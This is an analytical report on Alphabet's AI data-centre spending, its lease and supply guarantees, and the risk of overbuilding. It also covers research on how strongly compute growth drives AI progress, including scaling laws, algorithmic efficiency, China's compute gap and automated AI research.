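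Most of the commitments are long-term supply agreements that reserve factory capacity for parts such as chips, and Alphabet expects to fulfil them by 2030. Others are contracts for television and video rights, or for electricity that Alphabet must pay for even if it doesn't use it. The total therefore includes more than data centre spending, but the commitments limit how quickly Alphabet could cut its spending if demand for AI fell.

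### The other large builders

Alphabet's competitors are under similar pressure. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. According to TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025), the large US cloud companies together spent $121 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about 60% of it on servers. Alphabet accounted for $24 billion of the total, or a fifth.

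Epoch AI found that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the AI boom.

Companies without a profitable older business depend more on outside investors. Epoch AI studied Anthropic as an example and concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. Its reasoning applies to a company that investors are eager to fund, and smaller developers may find it harder to raise money.

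### How outsiders get TPUs

When Google rents out TPUs through its cloud service, it bears the risk that a chip will lose its value before rental income has covered its price.

In 2026 Google also began selling complete TPU systems for use in other companies' buildings. Alphabet says the product includes hardware, software, installation, support and an extended warranty. It has signed "a limited number of agreements", recorded the first revenue in the second quarter and expects most of the rest in 2027. Nowak forecasts sales of 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028.

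A sale moves most of the risk to the buyer, who bears the loss if the chips become obsolete. It also lets Google book the hardware revenue sooner, when the customer takes control of the system. However, some contracts let customers return equipment.

### Guaranteeing other companies' rent

A young AI company that wants to use TPUs also needs a data centre, and its own credit may not be good enough to get one. Developers borrow to build data centres and repay the loans from the rent, so lenders hesitate if the tenant is losing money and the lease runs for ten years or more. Google solves this by promising to cover the rent if the tenant stops paying. The developer can then borrow more cheaply because the lender is relying on Alphabet's credit instead of the tenant's.

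If a tenant defaults, Alphabet may use the building itself or sublet it. It can also end some guarantees early by making a payment. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as Google's way of selling chips in competition with Nvidia.

| Date | Signed guarantees of data centre leases |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| December 2025 | $16.9 billion |
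| June 2026 | $43.8 billion |
| September 2026 | $48.0 billion |

*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) also reports $27.7 billion of lease guarantees that Alphabet has promised but not yet signed. Alphabet has guaranteed another $22.8 billion of other companies' orders, mainly for power equipment with long delivery times, for plants that will later supply its data centres. Together with the $48 billion in the title, these guarantees total $98.5 billion.

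Growth in guarantees has shifted from buildings to power. Signed lease guarantees rose by only $4.2 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $26.8 billion in the first half of the year. Guarantees for power equipment tripled in the same quarter, from $7.6 billion. This fits the long waits for transformers and turbines, since suppliers must be able to finance an order before they can join the queue.

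Alphabet pays nothing unless a tenant or supplier fails, so $98.5 billion is the most it could lose, not an expected cost. But the failures would probably happen at the same time, because AI companies are most likely to stop paying rent when demand for AI falls. Google would then also have the least use for extra data centres and the most trouble finding new tenants.

Meanwhile, Alphabet is renting capacity for itself. In June 2026 it signed a short-term lease worth about $5.8 billion, to begin in the third quarter. It reports the lease alongside its data centre leases but doesn't name the owner or describe the property. Under US accounting rules, a short-term lease lasts at most a year. If this one covers a data centre and its chips, at close to the yearly costs above, it would provide around 0.6 gigawatts for a year. A company would pay that much for so short a time only if its own buildings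 weren't ready.

### Google as supplier, landlord's guarantor and investor

Anthropic, Google's best-known TPU customer, announced a deal with Google in October 2025 for up to one million TPUs, according to TipRanks's report on Alphabet's earnings call. At Nowak's sale price, a million Ironwood chips, about 1.1 gigawatts' worth, would cost about $28 billion. Renting them for several years would cost more, because the rent would also cover buildings, electricity and Google's profit.

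Google is also an investor in Anthropic. Alphabet has committed up to $20 billion in future funding to a private company it doesn't name, if the company meets operational and financial targets by 2030. The company is probably Anthropic. If so, the money could return to Google as payment for TPUs.

Crux AI, a computing venture of Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone, is a clearer case because Alphabet identifies it. Alphabet holds a minority stake in the venture and has promised $10 billion of lease guarantees for it. Alphabet's order backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. The contract is only 3% of the backlog, so it can't explain the backlog's growth, but it shows how a supplier can help create its own demand by investing in a customer and guaranteeing its leases.

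Such arrangements can make commercial sense. A car maker that lends to its customers sells more cars, and the loans are sound if the customers can repay them from their own income. Crux AI and Google's other partners will likewise need income from paying users.

### The case that companies are building too much

The basic worry is that AI revenue won't grow fast enough to justify the spending. In November, Fortune (2025) reported this concern, along with Nvidia's forecast that the industry would spend $3–4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. At $44 billion per gigawatt, even $3 trillion would build 68 gigawatts a year, more than four times the IT power of all the sites Epoch AI tracks today. Each year's construction would add about $650 billion to the annual revenue AI companies need to cover their computing costs, before they pay for staff or research.

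Depreciation makes this harder because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, so the expense reduces their profits later than it reduces their cash. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, less than a sixth of its capital expenditure. It also had $145.3 billion of assets, mostly unfinished data centres and servers awaiting installation, that weren't yet in service and so weren't depreciating.

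If Alphabet spends $200 billion in a year, with 60% going to equipment that lasts six years and the rest to buildings that last twenty, its annual depreciation rises by $24 billion. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, the increase is $44 billion a year, about as much as Google Cloud's annual operating profit at its current rate. Alphabet warns investors that technological change could shorten the useful life of its equipment.

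Reliance on a few customers is another risk. Few companies can use a gigawatt of chips, and several of those that can are unprofitable or compete with Google. Alphabet warns that if customers or partners don't meet their obligations, it may "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

Alphabet's wealth also depends partly on the success of other AI companies. Of its $216 billion in pre-tax profit in the first half of 2026, $136 billion came from gains in the value of shares it held, mainly in SpaceX, which owns the Colossus campuses, and in the unnamed private company. Alphabet hadn't sold most of these shares. In the third quarter, it lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. A sharp fall in the value of AI companies would reduce Alphabet's assets just as tenants began to call on its guarantees.

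### The case that demand is real

Google Cloud's results are the strongest evidence against overinvestment so far. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Cloud's revenue grew by 103% in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Growth had been 82% in the second quarter, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to demand for AI infrastructure and services. Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in the year to the third quarter, and its operating margin rose from 24% to 36% even though depreciation increased.

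Cloud's revenue in the third quarter was $15.6 billion higher than a year earlier, or $62 billion at a yearly rate. By the yearly cost estimate above, Alphabet needs about $20 billion a year to recover its 2025 capital expenditure of $91 billion, and about $44 billion a year to recover the $200 billion planned for 2026. The added revenue is three times the first amount and also exceeds the second. But it also has to cover staff and other costs, and it came mostly from equipment that Alphabet bought before the latest increase in spending.

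Two features of the accounts make Cloud look somewhat better than it is. Its revenue now includes sales of TPU systems, which don't bring in money every month as rentals do. Alphabet also reports the cost of developing its general AI models under central costs instead of in Cloud's results. Central costs totalled $5.8 billion in the second quarter, and subtracting all of them from Cloud's $8.8 billion profit for that quarter would still leave $3 billion.

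Alphabet also has an order backlog, which reached $567.7 billion in September. In June, when the backlog was $519.5 billion, the company expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years. That would bring in at least $130 billion a year, compared with Cloud's annualised revenue of $99 billion at the time. The backlog excludes contracts that customers can cancel, but Alphabet could still lose revenue if a customer runs out of money.

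Sellers of computing also report that they have little left to sell. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, cloud companies were sold out and even Nvidia's Ampere GPUs were fully used. Amazon described Trainium2 as largely sold out. Ampere dates from 2020, so some chips remain useful for at least five years, which counts against the three-year life in Epoch AI's most expensive case. These claims come from companies that benefit from strong demand, and a chip can be fully used while earning much less than it did when new.

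The evidence suggests that Google has too little capacity in 2026. It is paying billions for short-term space, and its cloud margins are rising, whereas a glut would push them down. It could still have too much capacity in 2030, because guarantees of up to 15 years and supply contracts lasting until the end of the decade depend on customers whose income is still uncertain.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

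Better data could narrow the disagreement considerably:

- **Rental prices of older chips.** If a four-year-old TPU or GPU still rents for half its original price, the usual depreciation schedules are reasonable. A fall of 80–90% would support the sceptics, even if every chip were busy.
- **The backlog by customer.** Outsiders need to know how much of it comes from companies that Google funds or guarantees, and how much from businesses that pay out of their own income.
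- **AI companies' income from users.** Payments from users can continue for as long as the service is worth its price, while money from investors can stop within months.
- **Computing sold, not just installed.** A rising share of idle capacity would be an early sign of a glut, and would appear before companies wrote down the value of their chips.

Alphabet already publishes one useful signal, the liability it records for its lease guarantees. This estimate reflects how likely tenants are to default and how much Alphabet could recover. It was $69 million in December 2025, or 0.4% of the guaranteed rent, and $815 million in June 2026, or 1.9%. The increase may be due to longer leases or weaker tenants rather than a worse outlook for AI, and even at 1.9% Alphabet expected to pay only a small part of the rent it had guaranteed.

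## How far infrastructure investment sets the pace of AI progress

Alphabet can earn a return on its infrastructure spending by serving existing models. That spending speeds up AI progress only if it produces working chips, developers use enough of those chips for training and experiments, and the extra training and experiments lead to better models.

### From money to working chips

Money committed today mostly pays for capacity in later years, because a large campus takes more than a year to build and its electrical transformers often take longer to arrive. A company can avoid the wait by renting a data centre that another company has already built. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year,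 more than it spent on computing in 2025.

A deal that moves chips from one developer to another doesn't add to the total supply. When many companies look for capacity at once, they bid up the price. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

The world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year, from 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025.

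Leading developers can expand their compute faster than the industry as a whole only while others still hold capacity they can take over. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, frontier compute would keep growing, but more slowly.

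There was little sign of a slowdown by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter and its growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### What developers use the chips for

A company's total computing capacity is a poor guide to how much it uses to train models, as Google's case shows. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers and runs Gemini for businesses. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal services such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including the Gemini models served through Cloud, gets slightly under half of the total. It is therefore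 unclear whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, even though OpenAI owns very little.

In July 2026, Pichai told investors that "we continue to be supply constrained", a claim that Google's $5.8 billion short-term lease supports. At the time, Google's model APIs were processing 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion three months earlier, and the company had just started its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4.

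Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. That is about two fifths of the capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, though some of the chips are for other companies. At Ironwood's power draw, 800,000 chips would need almost 0.9 gigawatts, so one quarter's shipments could fill one of the largest data centre campuses in the world.

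Even within research and development, most compute goes to work other than the final training run that produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies. They estimated the cost of final runs from the models' training compute, the chips' speed and utilisation, and typical rental prices.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
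|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money was spent on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Because chips often sit idle between experiments, the final training runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

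A company can spend more on compute without doing a larger final training run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The money went into working out what to train, which is harder for outsiders to observe than a model's size.

### Why equal gains need multiplied compute

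A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error, called the loss, falls as developers train it with more compute:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

Training cannot reduce the loss below a certain floor, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent sets how fast the loss above that floor shrinks with more training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and cited 0.154 from a DeepMind study that used different text.

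To cut the part of the loss above the floor by 10%, a developer needs 3.1 times as much compute with the first exponent and twice as much with the second. Each further 10% cut requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Halving that part of the loss takes 90 times as much compute even with the more favourable exponent. Developers who want steady improvement from scale alone therefore have to multiply their compute year after year, so a gigawatt, which seems large today, may seem modest in three years.

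Loss is a poor measure of what a model can do, and a small drop in loss sometimes comes with a large gain in usefulness. Forecasters therefore also use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

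### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much later AI would reach certain milestones if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two parts:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, so their rate of improvement depends on the compute that developers spend on experiments.

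In this model, compute drives progress twice, once through training and once through better algorithms. Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, from which Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take one working month requires about 4.4 doublings, which would take 5.1 years instead of 2.6.

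Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, they project that AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

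As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at every size. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute, at a similar slope in both families. A straight line fitted well over about four orders of magnitude, but the trend flattened somewhat at the top. Two families are a small sample, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

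The forecast depends more on the assumption that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, AI researchers could not speed up progress on a fixed number of chips. If human or AI labour also contributes, slower compute growth delays progress less, as long as that labour keeps growing.

More recent data also cast doubt on the rule. METR's 2026 measurements put the doubling time at four to seven months. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, close to the longer-run trend, so if the four-month pace is real, something other than faster compute growth must explain it. One likely cause is the new training methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

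### Getting more from the same chips

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed hundreds of models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, or about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

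The cost of using a model has fallen faster still. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

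Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing hardware, which implies that hardware becomes about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Better algorithms, smaller models and competition must account for the rest. Competition probably matters most at first, since companies can charge a premium for a performance level that nobody else offers. The cost of a given performance level falls by 66% a quarter at the start and by 32% a quarter two years later.

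Such estimates vary widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test, 3.2-fold on another, and from 10-fold to 1,000-fold in the price of tokens.

A 13-fold fall in cost measures how much cheaper it has become to match earlier capabilities, not how many fewer chips developers need to improve their best models. Companies often do this by training a small model on the output of a large one, which someone had to train first. But if each answer takes fewer chips, a company can serve the same users and have more chips left for research, at least until lower prices attract more users.

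Hardware also improves in ways that peak speed doesn't measure. Epoch AI found that the industry's capacity to serve AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning should benefit too, because much of its computation is the same as in serving.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

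The figures above treat compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this. They took a small modern language model, removed improvements made since 2017 one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings, including those from the switch to the modern design, gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the changes combined gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. Even with estimates from other studies for better data and other changes, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

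They found most of the missing gain in two changes that matter more as models grow. The first was the 2017 switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token after another, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they lowered the target loss. The second was the 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling, hardly helps a small model but saves a lot of compute on a large one.

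| Source of the gain, at 2023 training scale | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows make up 88% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in the same period, less than hardware did.

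If some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale, part of the yearly progress credited to algorithms comes from the growth of compute. A developer who stopped adding chips would also lose some of the algorithmic gains. Researchers with few chips would struggle to discover an advance like the transformer, because its advantage might not show up in a small experiment.

The estimate extrapolates a long way. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while the 352-fold figure applies to runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Most of the gain still depended on scale when the researchers changed the difference between the two designs' exponents by 25% in either direction, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in the exponents and judged them negligible, but it inferred them from published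 results of many different models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments.

Their study also stops in 2023 and covers neither reinforcement learning nor reasoning models. They cite an estimate that reasoning alone improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling were rare discoveries, so they don't show that the next improvements will depend on scale as much. The result is good evidence against assuming that the 2.8-fold yearly gain would continue if compute stopped growing, but it doesn't establish what the gain would be.

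### China's smaller data centres

US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to the best chips, which makes China a rough test of how much capacity matters. If capacity alone determined model quality, Chinese models should be far behind.

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images. Four of the buildings have enough cooling equipment for AI chips, about 286 megawatts in total. Vapour over a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans helped show that three of these were running; one had not yet started. From Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye infer that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100,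 and 8,000 older chips.

That comes to 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The table compares Horinger with a larger Chinese site, whose chips may belong to ByteDance, and with Colossus 2 in August 2026. Its data come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Colossus 2*.

| Site | IT power | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW | Projection |
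|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | 141,000 in early 2028 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 | 388,000 in Q3 2027 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and needs more than twice as much power for the same amount of computing. By late November, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which lowers Horinger's relative capacity to 5.5%.

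The gap comes mainly from the chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly threefold to ninefold.

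Google's Papillion site had about 80,000 H100 equivalents when it held the record in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. By that measure, Horinger is more than two years behind. Chinese models are much closer to US models. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, puts the US lead at three to six months, now stretching to nine.

Chinese developers also use data centres abroad, so this doesn't necessarily mean that capacity matters little. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a report that they will have remote access there to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity. Parekh adds that companies have smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Comparing single sites also exaggerates the American advantage, because three companies share Colossus 2.

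Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, is harder to account for. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A developer who distils a stronger model benefits from the compute that went into it. More generally, followers can skip many failed experiments once they know what worked for the leader. Since experiments and other exploratory work take up most of an R&D budget, skipping some of that work can save more than making the final training run cheaper.

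Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their data. A follower should be able to spend a larger share on final runs, and MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish whether the effect exists.

China's record is therefore better evidence about what it takes to follow the frontier than about what it takes to lead. It shows that a developer can stay within months of the frontier with much less domestic capacity, as long as others pay to advance the frontier and their results leak out. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, assumes that everyone benefits from new algorithms. If leading companies keep their advances secret, followers could fall behind for longer, according to the paper, though they would still catch up eventually if the industry shared some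 of its progress. The US government and US developers are now trying to block smuggling, remote access and distillation together, according to Parekh. If the Chinese lag grows well beyond nine months as a result, that would be much stronger evidence that compute sets the pace.

### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they could invent better algorithms without more chips, progress could speed up even if construction stopped. In the extreme case, which economists call a software-only intelligence explosion, better AI finds better algorithms, which further improve the AI.

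How far infrastructure investment sets the pace of AI progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 between compute and research labour means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses 2% more compute per researcher. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits overall progress.

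If compute and labour count equally in research, and AI multiplies the labour a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, the standard formula gives very different results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate, which counted compute in FLOP, was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes.

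The second version counted experiments at close to the size of the latest models. It gave an elasticity of substitution of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which compute and labour are perfect complements. Models had grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that more staff could not replace large experiments.

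Both estimates use only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In Denain and Wu's later estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D computing as on final runs, though the two studies may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't bias the results. But with a fixed ratio, the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. This makes the second estimate especially weak. The second version might still be closer to the truth if some improvements appear only at large scale.

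In a study from autumn 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much one generation of AI helps to build the next. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much faster engineers say they work with AI, the researchers estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which is below the threshold but rising. They describe the calculation as rough, and workers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence.

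*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement. AI can learn to do a larger share of research tasks, or it can do the tasks it already knows with less compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more of them. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

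In Tadepalli's model, a return above 1 means that each doubling of research effort produces enough progress to more than double the effort again. The estimated return is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide uncertainty. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains and none of the fifth with the slowest.

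The 49% is probably too high as an overall probability, because the model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for their experiments and for training new models, where Whitfill and Wu found the bottleneck in their second estimate. Gundlach and colleagues' findings also suggest a lower probability, since efficiency gains that depend on larger training runs would slow if compute stopped growing. However, all of these estimates rely on past data, and AI's contribution to research is growing quickly.

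AI systems that do research can probably loosen the limit that infrastructure places on AI progress somewhat, by planning experiments better and using chips more efficiently. Whether they can remove it depends on numbers that only the leading companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask those companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide R&D spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of advances comes from AI.

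### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or companies that wanted to slow AI progress could try to limit new data centres. Large sites are hard to hide and take so long to build that outsiders usually have time to notice them. The Horinger study shows that outsiders can do this even when the owner publishes little. But the study's confidence interval spans a factor of four, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites in its database held only 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

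A halt to new construction would also take effect slowly. Campuses already under construction would keep opening unless the halt covered them too, and owners could replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings.

Developers could also devote more of their existing compute to final training runs. If OpenAI had used half of its 2024 R&D compute for these runs instead of a tenth, it could have trained models with five times as much compute in total, which is about a year's growth at the recent pace, but it would have had to give up many experiments. The leading developers could also take over more of the capacity that other companies use today.

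The effect after that depends on the disagreements above. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually slow towards zero as ideas became harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on compute, including regulatory ones, to slow algorithmic progress substantially. But if automated researchers can replace large experiments, a limit on construction would slow progress much less, and developers would have a stronger reason to use their chips for automated research.

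Limits on the size of training runs, or on how much compute goes to automated research, could take effect much sooner but would be harder to enforce. Satellite images can show that a building is drawing power, but inspectors would need the operator's records to tell whether its chips were training a model, running experiments or answering users.
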